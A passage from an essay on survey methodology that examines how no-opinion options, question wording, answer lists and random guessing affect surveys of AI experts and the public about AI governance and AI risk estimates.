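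It is hard to say how much lower, but we can work out what would change the order. The published shares amount to about 79 professors for a department and 47 for a global body. Suppose that 43 professors, a fifth of the sample, would have declined to answer if they could. If their answers were distributed like everyone else's, the department would keep its lead without them. For the global body to come first, about 38 of the 43 would have to have ticked "Department of AI" and only 5 the global body. This could happen if nearly everyone who guesses picks the same respectable answer, but it isn't very likely. A fifth is only an example, and the order could change more easily if more professors were guessing.

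### Whether filters remove guesses or real opinions

Everyone whom the filter screens out on a fictitious issue was right to decline, but on a real issue some of them may have had an opinion. The filter on the question about Soviet leaders reduced the share of people who gave an opinion from 85% to 62%, so about a quarter of the opinions disappeared. These may have been guesses, or views that people held but could no longer be bothered to report.

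*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) covers nine experiments in three household surveys. Presser, who had done much of the early work on filters, was a co-author. The researchers reasoned that if no-opinion options remove guesses, the remaining answers should be better, so people should repeat them more consistently in a later interview, and the answers should change when something important in the question changes. They found no such improvement.

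Surprisingly, answers didn't become more consistent with a filter. Suppose the correlation between answers in two interviews is 0.4 without a filter, and the quarter of opinions that a filter removes are all coin flips. Random answers add nothing to the correlation, so removing them should raise it to about 0.4 ÷ 0.75, or 0.53. An increase of that size would be easy to detect in a large survey. If it doesn't appear, many of the people who decline must have had opinions about as steady as everyone else's.

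Krosnick and colleagues also found that the no-opinion option was more popular among people with less schooling, among those who put little effort into answering, and towards the end of the questionnaire. This suggests satisficing, since "no opinion" is an answer that needs no thought. People chose it more often when they answered secretly than when they had to speak to the interviewer. Krosnick and colleagues take this as another sign of low effort, reasoning that people try less hard when nobody is watching. But it could equally mean that people find it easier to admit in private that they have no view, which would make the secret answers more honest. Surveys of AI experts mostly take place online, without an interviewer present.

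Gilljam and Granberg (1993) found in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* that some people who answer "don't know" have real opinions. They used a Swedish survey with three questions about nuclear power. The first offered a no-opinion option, which 15% chose. The other two did not, and only 3% and 4% failed to answer them. Most of the people who first said they had no opinion therefore answered both of the later questions in the same interview.

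| | Had an opinion on the first question | Had no opinion on the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two later answers | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Votes in the nuclear power referendum that the later answers predicted correctly | 94% | 76% |

These people's answers predicted 76% of their votes, which guesses would not have done, so many of them clearly leaned one way. But their answers were much less consistent than other people's. The correlation of 0.41 could mean that half of them had views as firm as everyone else's and the other half were guessing, or that they all had weak views. Researchers who discard every "don't know" lose the people who lean one way, but forcing everyone to choose adds noise.

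These results don't transfer directly to AI experts choosing an institution. Before the survey, Sweden had held a national campaign and a referendum on nuclear power, so even people who told the interviewer they had no opinion had heard the arguments and had probably voted. Hardly any computer scientists have had to take a position on whether a treaty organisation should license AI models. On a subject like this, a filter would remove more guesses and fewer real opinions, so the case for using one is stronger than it was for nuclear power. The case is weaker for questions such as whether companies should be free to regulate themselves, because many experts have long had a view on them.

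The argument that no-opinion options encourage laziness also depends on the respondents. Krosnick and colleagues found the problem mainly among people with little schooling, and AI researchers are highly educated. But they are also busy, and a professor who answers a survey between two meetings may choose "no opinion" just to finish sooner.

### The public's most common answer on who should run AI

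One recent survey shows what can happen when people may turn down every institution on a list. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 US adults through a panel run by RAND, an American research organisation. They collected the answers in March and April 2025 and published them in July 2026. Respondents were members of the public, not experts, but they faced a choice much like the one that Axios had given the professors. The questionnaire asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and listed these answers in random order:

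- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common single answer. More than half of those who chose a substantive option picked one of the two partnerships.

Together, these two facts mean that at least about a fifth of respondents chose "none of the above". If exactly 20% had, the partnerships would have shared more than half of the other 80%, or more than 40%, so at least one of them would have beaten "none of the above". The true figure must therefore be higher, unless many people chose "no oversight necessary" and Sargent and colleagues did not count that as a substantive option.

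This also means that "more than half" could be well under half of the public. If 30% chose "none of the above", for example, the two partnerships together might have had only just over 35% of all answers. In a multinational partnership several governments would work together, while in a public-private partnership a government would share control with companies, so someone who wants one may strongly dislike the other.

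Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to say. That is plausible, but a person with a strong opinion, who has thought hard about AI and trusts neither governments nor companies with it, would also choose "none of the above". The survey had no separate "don't know" option to distinguish these people.

Their statistical model gives some help. It estimates how each answer depends on people's age, sex and income, and on how they rated three things from 0 to 10: the importance of monitoring advanced AI, the importance of American leadership in AI, and their concern about Chinese leadership. From the published coefficients we can calculate how likely a given person is to choose "none of the above". Take a woman born between 1965 and 1979 with a household income of $50,000 to $99,999:

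| Her three ratings | "None of the above" | Multinational partnership | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 45% | 25% | 6% |
| All 8 | 23% | 34% | 14% |
| All 10 | 13% | 38% | 20% |

People who care most about who controls AI are therefore the least likely to reject every institution. We would expect the opposite if "none of the above" came mainly from people who were alarmed about AI and trusted nobody. The pattern better fits people without much of an opinion, or people who give middling ratings and then choose an easy answer. For a man with the same age, income and ratings of 8, the figure is 14% instead of 23%. This difference doesn't show that the men had thought more about AI, because it resembles the result for the Public Affairs Act in Britain, where more men than women gave an opinion on a law that didn't exist.

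None of this appears in the abstract, where Sargent and colleagues call the results "striking" and write that the preferred forms of governance were multinational and public-private partnerships. They say that respondents chose from six kinds of organisation, but leave out the seventh answer, which was the most popular. In the text of the paper they are more careful in places, and conclude that many Americans have not yet formed clear preferences about institutions, although they claim earlier that the public "holds strong views" on them. A reader who sees only the abstract will think that Americans have already decided which institutions they prefer.

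Support for international control of AI is probably not just a product of guessing, however. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked citizens to judge imaginary proposals that varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether public authorities or private companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People tended to prefer safety, public control and international cooperation. In this design, respondents who choose at random don't favour any feature, so they make the preferences look weaker without creating new ones. Respondents who choose the words that sound better could still create a preference, since "international" sounds pleasant to many people who know nothing about treaties.

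Even if a fifth or more of the public declines to choose an institution, we can't infer that a fifth of computer science professors would. When asked about training data, 5% of AI researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public, but training data is closer to the researchers' work than the choice of an institution is.

### Letting experts say why they have no answer

An expert may have no answer because she knows too little about the options, because she knows them well but can't decide, or because she thinks the question is too vague. A single "don't know" option groups all these people together, so the best-informed and worst-informed respondents can be counted as the same. The difference matters a lot when the question is about a choice between institutions, because respondents who know too little need information about how agencies and treaties work, while those who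 find the question vague need a better question.

A survey of philosophers separates these reasons. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about the main disputes in their field in 2009 and again in 2020. The second survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), had 100 questions and 1,785 respondents. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and could accept more than one. If none of the views suited them, they could say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, that there was no fact of the matter, or that they held an alternative view.

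Respondents used these answers much more on some questions than on others. On free will, which every philosophy student comes across, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism (the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything we do), 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will, leaving about 11% for everything else. On Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle about whether to take one box or two when someone has already predicted your choice, 39% would take two boxes and 31% one, leaving about 30% for everything else.

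In the 2009 survey, 47% of the 931 philosophers chose neither answer to Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers offered "insufficiently familiar with the issue" as a separate answer, and about half of those who chose neither, nearly a quarter of all respondents, picked it. Around 13% of all respondents said they were undecided. In the 2020 survey, the share choosing neither answer was 30%. This drop doesn't show that philosophers had made up their minds, because the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question, while the 2009 percentages count everyone.

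Philosophers working on ethics or the history of philosophy may never have studied decision theory, so they were in a similar position to computer scientists asked about treaties. Their colleagues would also expect them to have heard of Newcomb's problem, yet a large share admitted that they didn't know it well enough. This is the best evidence here that experts will use such an option when they have one. However, Newcomb's problem is a question within philosophy, and people either recognise its name or don't. A professor who sees the words "federal agency" will recognise them at once, and may not notice how little she knows about what such an agency could do.

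*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 480 people who work on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. It asked whether they agreed or disagreed with 32 statements. Those who did not want to take a side could say that they were insufficiently informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to answer.

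One statement was that governments should regulate the development and use of language systems, and 41% agreed. This question is about preferences and is close to the subject of AI governance, but it doesn't name an institution. Letting respondents call a question ill-posed would be especially useful when they are asked to choose between institutions, because a vague answer such as "a new agency" may trouble the best-informed researchers most.

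## What changes when the wording or the list of answers changes

A split-sample experiment can test the effect of wording with only one interview per person. For example, a pollster might ask a randomly chosen half of a group of computer scientists whether the government should forbid companies to publish their most powerful AI models, and ask the other half whether it should allow them to. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

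A gap between the answers to two versions of a question can mean different things, depending on what the pollster changed. Forbidding something and not allowing it amount to the same policy, so people whose answers depend on the verb are responding to something besides the policy. But if the pollster adds an option, or explains what a treaty organisation can do, even someone with a settled view may have good reason to answer differently.

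Researchers have run these experiments on the public since 1940, and they later included doctors, philosophers and politicians. Their experiments on AI researchers have mostly tested forecasts. Nobody appears to have varied the wording of a question about which institution should govern AI.

### Forbidding, adding a middle option and removing the list

In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg reported the results in *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941). Among people who gave an opinion, 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant, but the gap remained. This time 48% would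 not allow the speeches and 21% would forbid them.

In 1940, therefore, at least 21 in every 100 people would have said no both to forbidding the speeches and to allowing them. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz argued in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986) that these are largely people who don't care much either way. Forbidding and allowing both sound like government actions, and indifferent people are reluctant to support either. But someone who mildly but really disliked the speeches could also say no twice, because "forbid" sounds harsh. Bregje Holleman later found that the two questions measure the same attitude, and that people differ in how they turn it into a yes or a no. So if few AI researchers would forbid companies to publish their models, we can't conclude that most would allow it.

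Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of offering a middle answer. They asked some people whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict, and offered others a third answer, "about the same as they are now". On questions like this, offering the middle answer usually raised the share who gave it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The additional people who chose it came from both sides in roughly equal proportion, so the balance between the sides hardly changed.

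Adding a middle answer can change a headline even when it draws the same share of experts from each side. If experts favour a new agency by 60% to 40%, and 20% of each side would choose to leave things as they are if offered that answer, the result becomes 48% to 32%. The agency still leads, but a journalist can no longer write that most experts want it. The October 2023 survey of professors had no middle answer on whether to stockpile AI chips. One might have attracted many of the 72% who chose one of the two hedged answers.

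The largest effects come from removing the list. Schuman and Presser asked people what was the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. From a list, 62% picked "to think for themselves", but only 5% gave a similar answer when they had to supply their own. Many of the others may well have valued independent thinking but not thought of it, or taken it for granted.

In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. Another group saw a list of those four problems, with an invitation to name a different one if they preferred, and about 60% chose one of the four. Adding "other" to a list evidently doesn't undo the list's influence, since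 most people take it as a guide to the sort of answer the pollster wants.

The 37% of professors who chose a "Department of AI" in the 2023 Axios survey also picked it from a list. If Generation Lab had asked them to name the best body themselves, as O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their greatest worry, many might have written "the government" or named an existing agency. Their answers would show how many professors already had a new department in mind. They wouldn't prove that the 37% were guessing, because recognising a good idea is easier than coming up with it.

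### Whether strong opinions reduce the effect

In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (1988), Krosnick and Schuman tested whether wording mainly affects people who have no real opinion. They found that people who felt strongly about an issue, thought it important or were sure of their view were usually affected about as much as everyone else. The main exception was the middle answer, which appealed more to people who felt less strongly.

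This is hard to reconcile with Hippler and Schwarz's explanation that indifferent people cause the gap between "forbid" and "allow". People may be poor judges of how strong their opinions are. Or people with strong opinions about free speech may still not know how to answer a question that describes the policy awkwardly.

We can't use the size of a wording effect to count the people who have no attitude. If two versions of a question produce results 20 points apart, some of the people whose answers depend on the wording may have real but moderate views. Some people with no view may also give the same answer to both versions, for instance by always agreeing.

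### Doctors, philosophers and politicians

The best-known experiments suggest that these effects also occur among experts answering questions in their own field. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues asked physicians, patients and students to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment and 34 are alive after five years. All 100 survive radiation, but 22 are alive after five years. Some participants read these figures as the number of people who lived, and others as the number who died.

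The two descriptions contain the same information, but 84% of the physicians chose surgery when they read about survival, compared with 50% when they read about deaths. A 10% risk of dying during the operation evidently seems worse than a 90% chance of surviving it. The wording affected physicians about as much as patients, although physicians work with such figures all the time.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, you have to push a man into its path. People who read the pushing version first judge pulling the switch more harshly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order affected professional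 philosophers as much as academics in other fields. Making them wait and think about different ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

They also asked participants whether they had held a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment. The order of the questions affected those who said yes as much as the rest. This casts doubt on filter questions, which rely on people's own reports of whether they have an opinion. But philosophers discuss the trolley problem because the arguments are so evenly balanced, and question order may matter less on a subject where the arguments clearly favour one side.

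Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018). The wording of risks strongly affected the politicians' choices too, and they were more inclined than ordinary citizens to stick with a policy described as the existing one. Experts might likewise favor one way of governing AI over others if a survey labels it "the current approach".

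In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer analysed 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually reacted in much the same way. Where their opinions differed, it was often because the groups differed in traits such as age, sex and education, rather than in what they knew.

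These results are consistent with the finding that politicians give much steadier answers than the public when researchers interview them again, because those repeat interviews kept the wording the same. A politician can give the same answer to the same question for six years and still answer differently when the question describes the risks another way. Asking experts the same question again therefore doesn't test whether their answers depend on its wording.

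### Two dates for nearly the same event

The most thorough wording experiments on AI researchers come from the AI Impacts surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, with 2,778. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their answers still show how researchers react to wording, though AI has changed too much since then for the answers to be useful as forecasts.

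In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be better at every occupation, or very nearly. But the respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would reach this level by 2047 for tasks, and not until 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

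Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The questions about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the questions about occupations didn't. Respondents who got the occupations version had also just estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. If so, the earlier questions changed which considerations came to mind, as Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts.

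In a second experiment, the researchers changed only the form of the answer. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how probable the milestone was within three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put a 50% chance at 17 years and the second at 34.

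These answers conflict. If the chance is 50% after 17 years, it must be at least 50% after 20, but the second group put it lower. The periods on the questionnaire may have suggested that 40 years was a reasonable time to wait. Some respondents also struggled with the format. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from about 200 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, even though the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later.

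The trend in the forecasts is more trustworthy than either date. The researchers used the same mix of questions in both years, so wording can't explain why the forecast moved closer. Even the longer of the two estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from both halves together in 2022.

### A median of 5%

The answers on human extinction look much steadier. Everyone in the 2023 survey had to estimate how likely it was that the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly everyone then got one of three more direct questions, assigned at random:

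| What respondents estimated | Median answer | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concludes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* about them that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, however the question is worded. The medians support this, but they are less informative than they look, because most people answer in round numbers. The median is 5% when 47% of a group say 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do, so a difference of four points, which could easily be chance, was enough to double it.

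For the same reason, the median can stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median stayed at 5%, even though the average estimate fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

The question's meaning did affect the answers a little. Fewer people gave 10% or more when the question covered only the next 100 years, as they should, and the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. But extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Respondents rated it at least as likely, which makes sense only if they think loss of control accounts for nearly all of the danger.

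The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The example given for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and the example for "a little" was that it had come up in conversation a few times. Among people who chose either answer, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. AI Impacts uses this to argue that the result isn't due to researchers with a special interest in the danger, and it is strong evidence for that particular claim.

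It is also a reason to doubt that the figure reflects an existing view. A person who can't remember thinking about a subject can't have had an estimate of it before the survey. She may have worked one out on the spot from what she knows about AI, as Ben did with institutions, or picked a number that sounds small but not negligible, as 5% does to many people. If most of those with no estimate of their own choose 5% for this reason, every version of the question will produce about the same median, and the agreement between versions will be weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

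AI Impacts has two good replies to the objection that people who answered 5% were trying to express a tiny number. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. And many respondents gave much higher figures, so it would be strange if only the 5% answers were confused. But neither reply rules out that people who had no estimate settled on 5% because it felt suitably cautious.

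An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues suggests that the form of the answer can matter a great deal. They gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in" some number. The graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts points out that this result is surprising, that only one study seems to have found it, and that AI researchers may be better with numbers. These are fair objections, but nobody has yet tried the same test on AI researchers, and it would do more to settle the question than another version with percentages.

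People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. Thinking about it might make people more concerned, or concerned people might think about it more. The published breakdowns also conflict. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while in another the median for people who had "thought more" is 5%. They can't both be right if they describe the same group and question, so this comparison is weak evidence.

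In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, up from 73% in 2022, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. This is good for the sample, because people who find the idea of extinction silly didn't leave in large numbers. But it also means that people who had never thought about extinction gave a probability anyway. Respondents couldn't skip the question on long-run effects.

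AI researchers probably had a real opinion about the rough size of the risk, but not about the exact number. Most of them, including those who had given it little thought, were unwilling to call the risk negligible. Whether they would have said 2%, 5% or 10% probably depended a good deal on which answers the questionnaire made easy to give.

### From forecasts to preferences

Forecasts of this kind are probably easier to shift than preferences about institutions. They require a number on a scale with no obvious reference points, and few people already have a date in mind for the automation of all labour. The format has less influence on answers when people choose from a short list. For example, a professor who deeply distrusts AI companies will reject self-regulation however the pollster phrases it.

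When a change in wording changes experts' forecasts, it mainly reveals error. If one group says 17 years and another says 34, at least one of them is wrong. A wording effect on a preference can instead reveal mixed feelings, which is useful to know. An expert who prefers a department when the question mentions speed and a treaty when it mentions global risks may see merit in both.

Two lessons carry over to questions about governance. Earlier questions can change later answers, so a survey that asks about an AI arms race just before asking who should govern AI may find more support for a treaty than one that asks about faulty products first. The researchers also gave inconsistent answers about their own field, and they know less about agencies and treaties, so there is little reason to expect more consistent answers there.

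Grace and colleagues ran one wording experiment on a preference, asking how much society should prioritise research on AI safety. Half of the 1,329 respondents saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, on measuring and reducing bias. Overall, 70% wanted safety research to have more priority than it had, and the fifth example made practically no difference. With this many respondents, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as small as about a sixth of a standard deviation.

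This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Anyone who had read four examples of safety research knew roughly what the question meant before reading the fifth. Most people also find it easy to support more safety research. To learn how firm a preference for an AI department is, researchers would need to change something that might matter, such as whether the question mentions that Congress would have to create the department.

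### Why support for a ban can fall by 19 points

A poll of American voters shows how much the alternative on offer can matter. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters answered questions online on 10 and 11 June. Several questions made them choose between two policies for a data centre in their area:

| Choice | Share for each policy |
|---|---|
| Ban it, or allow it with no AI-specific rules | 57% ban, 21% allow |
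| Ban it, or allow it with guardrails | 38% ban, 47% allow |
| Allow it with guardrails, or allow it with no AI-specific rules | 73% guardrails, 6% no rules |

Support for the ban fell by 19 percentage points, although the AI Policy Institute states that the wording of the ban was identical both times. Voters could have produced this drop without changing their minds, so it need not be a wording effect. Take a voter who would most like a data centre with guardrails, regards a ban as second best, and likes a data centre without rules least. She will choose the ban in the first question and the guardrails in the other two. All three answers follow from the same ranking, and she would give them again if asked next year.

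If all voters had fixed rankings, at least 19% of them would have to choose the ban in the first question but not in the second. The overall results fit fixed rankings, since guardrails beat the ban, the ban beats no rules, and guardrails beat no rules by the widest margin.

But voters without fixed rankings could also have produced these results. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers, which sounds better than "no AI-specific rules". A voter who had never thought about data centres might choose whichever policy sounded more responsible. A survey could test this by asking the same people to choose between each pair of policies and counting how many answer in line with one ranking. People who guess would sometimes contradict themselves, choosing guardrails over a ban, a ban over no rules, and no rules over guardrails. The report doesn't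 say whether the same voters answered both questions about the ban.

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation, though it describes its research as independent. It published its question wording, so readers can check what people agreed to. Among its questions offering a choice between two policies, the largest majority preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. The standards would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the other option made users responsible for anything illegal. A critic of regulation would have described the no-regulation option more attractively. The institute also measured support for federal oversight with eight questions and stresses that a majority supported it on every one. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, but the questions also covered different policies, so wording alone may not explain the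 range.

Lists of institutions have the same problem as pairs of policies. The 2023 list for professors divided the US government into three answers (a new department, Congress and the White House), which together got 57%. It combined every kind of international arrangement into one answer, which got 22%. If the list had offered one answer for the US government and separate ones for a treaty, a UN agency and an international research laboratory, the results might have been very different, even with the same professors and the same preferences. The list also didn't include an existing agency, which might have been the first choice of some professors who chose the new department. The department's 37% therefore depends on the other six answers, even if every professor had a settled view.

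### Randomised proposals

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by varying the whole policy at random. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, 14,239 adults in seven countries compared pairs of the imaginary proposals described earlier. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, governments or technology firms, and national or international rules. A computer chose these three features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a proposal's chances of being chosen. The participants were members of the public, not AI experts.

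People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The features closest to a choice of institution mattered much less. Government control rather than control by firms raised a proposal's chances by about 3 points, and international rather than national rules also raised them by about 3 points.

A proposal's position on the screen had a larger effect than either. People chose the first of the two proposals 55.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. We would see this gap if about one choice in nine went to the first proposal regardless of its content and the rest split evenly. Each feature appeared equally often in both positions, so this doesn't distort the averages, but it suggests that many people were not weighing the proposals very carefully.

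Answers also depended on how many proposals people had already judged. Everyone judged three sets of proposals, on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, in random order. Compared with the first set people saw, the preference for control by governments rather than firms was about 4 points stronger in the second and about 3 points stronger in the third. Combined with the overall effect, this implies that the preference was only about half a point in the first set. People may have formed the preference as they compared proposals, or they may just have needed practice to express one they already had. An ordinary survey, which asks the question once, would record only the weak initial preference.

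The answers also depended on which use of AI was being considered. People clearly preferred government control in policing and warfare but not in the workplace, and they favored international rules most for warfare. A question about who should regulate "AI" doesn't specify a use, so an expert who happens to think of autonomous weapons may choose a treaty and one who thinks of hiring software may choose a national agency, even if the two would agree about both uses.

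Still, the preferences showed some patterns that guessing wouldn't produce. People who had said earlier that their country should cooperate with others, even at some cost to its sovereignty, favoured international rules, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference. Chinese respondents leaned towards national rules and strongly towards government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. These patterns suggest that people judged the proposals by more general values, as many AI experts probably do when they consider an unfamiliar institution.

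The respondents closest to experts were 1,632 people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. Their preference for government over firms was about 9 points stronger than that of people with none of these characteristics, but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international. This fits the idea that educated people are more likely to clearly dislike self-regulation than to have a clear view on which public body should replace it, though very few of the 1,632 can have been AI researchers.

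### The same choice twice in one interview

The researchers could have estimated how much of this was guessing by showing people one of the pairs again at the end, but they didn't. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. They reran eight published experiments in which Americans had chosen between two random profiles, such as political candidates, immigrants or climate agreements. After five choices, participants saw the first pair again, with the two sides swapped.

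When people saw the same pair twice, they made the same choice 77% of the time on average, with a range of 73% to 81% across the eight experiments. Random choices would match 50% of the time. Memory can't explain much of the agreement, since none of the 9,472 participants in the wider project reported noticing a repeated pair.

When Clayton and colleagues asked people ordinary questions about their party and two policy issues, and asked again about a week later, 87% to 97% gave the same answer, compared with 80% for choices between candidates. The choices were less consistent partly because the candidates differed in several ways at once, and a voter may like one candidate's economic policy and the other's party. Experts who choose between institutions face similar trade-offs.

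Clayton and colleagues use the repeated pair to correct their results. They assume that everyone has a true preference and reports the opposite with some probability, τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of people who repeat their choice is:

share repeated = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If 77% of people repeat their choice when asked again, about one answer in eight is the wrong way round (τ ≈ 0.13). These errors multiply every measured effect by 1 − 2τ, here about 0.73, so dividing by that number corrects for them. If people in the AI study were equally consistent, the 3-point preference for international rules would be about 4 points after correction.

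This is Achen's model again, and Converse's would fit the 77% just as well. Perhaps 54% of people have a firm preference and always report it, while the other 46% flip a coin each time and repeat their choice half the time by chance (0.54 + 0.46 × ½ = 0.77). The guessers would then have no true preference to restore, and the 3 points would be an average of about 5.5 points among people with views and zero among the rest.

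Asking about the same pair twice also can't show that anyone had a view before the survey. A computer scientist who had never compared a national agency with a treaty organisation could work out an answer the first time, then reason the same way ten minutes later and give the same answer. But if she chose differently the second time, we would know that her answer didn't last until the end of the questionnaire.

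## How to design, read and report governance results

Some experts who pick an institution in a survey are probably guessing, and nobody knows how many. Some political scientists think this needn't matter, because random answers cancel out in a large group. If they are right, readers can trust a survey's totals even when they can't trust individual answers.

### Whether random answers cancel out

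Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, conclude that aggregate survey results reflect a real collective opinion, even though most people know little about politics. They collected surveys of the American public from 1935 to the late 1980s and found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of these, the result changed by less than 6 percentage points. When opinion did change, the change was usually small and nearly always followed something that could explain it, such as a war or a recession.

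Stable totals don't prove this on their own, since people who guess can produce the same total twice. Page and Shapiro countered that coin flips would always split people evenly, while real results range from even splits to huge majorities, and that the answers to different questions fit together sensibly. This rules out coin flips, but not the guessing seen with the fictitious Public Affairs Act, where many people followed whatever cue the question gave them. If guessers tend to pick the answer that sounds most respectable, their answers will also be lopsided and stable.

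Even truly random guesses, which favor neither option on average, shrink the leading option's lead. Suppose that 60 out of 100 experts have a view, and that 42 of them prefer a department and 18 a treaty. The other 40 answer by flipping a coin. If they split evenly, the survey will show 62% for the department and 38% for the treaty. The department still leads, but by 24 points instead of the 40 it has among people with views.

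The political scientist Scott Althaus raises a more serious objection in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. He complains that researchers widely accepted the cancelling-out argument with little direct evidence. He notes that Page and Shapiro, relying on it, expected the public's collective view on how many missiles a country needs for deterrence to be as sensible as its view on prayer in schools. By the same logic, computer scientists' choice between a department and a treaty would be as meaningful as their views on training data.

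*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) tested the argument by simulating how respondents to American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 would have answered if they had all been well informed. The simulated results often differed from the real ones, partly because some groups knew much more about politics than others.

An invented example with AI researchers shows why uneven knowledge matters. Suppose 80 out of 100 industry researchers have a view on institutions, compared with 40 out of 100 academics, and everyone else flips a coin:

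| | Industry | Academics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a view and choose the department | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Have a view and choose the treaty | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Guess the department | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Guess the treaty | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **All who choose the department** | **34** | **58** | **92 (46%)** |
| **All who choose the treaty** | **66** | **42** | **108 (54%)** |

Industry researchers with a view prefer the treaty by 70% to 30%, and academics with a view prefer the department by the same margin. If the guessers learned about institutions and then divided like the rest of their group, the two options would tie at 100 each. The treaty leads in the survey because more industry researchers than academics had a view, and the guesses, though perfectly random, didn't correct for this difference.

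Not everyone trusts Althaus's simulations. A blog post, *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who pointed out that the simulated public was more opposed to government services but also more supportive of taxation. This odd combination may mean that the simulation picked up something about well-informed people other than their knowledge. No simulation can show how uninformed people would react to learning more, but Althaus's argument doesn't need the simulated figures to be exact. Whether guesses cancel out depends on who guesses and which answers they pick, and nobody has measured either among AI experts.

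### How guessing could change the 2023 result

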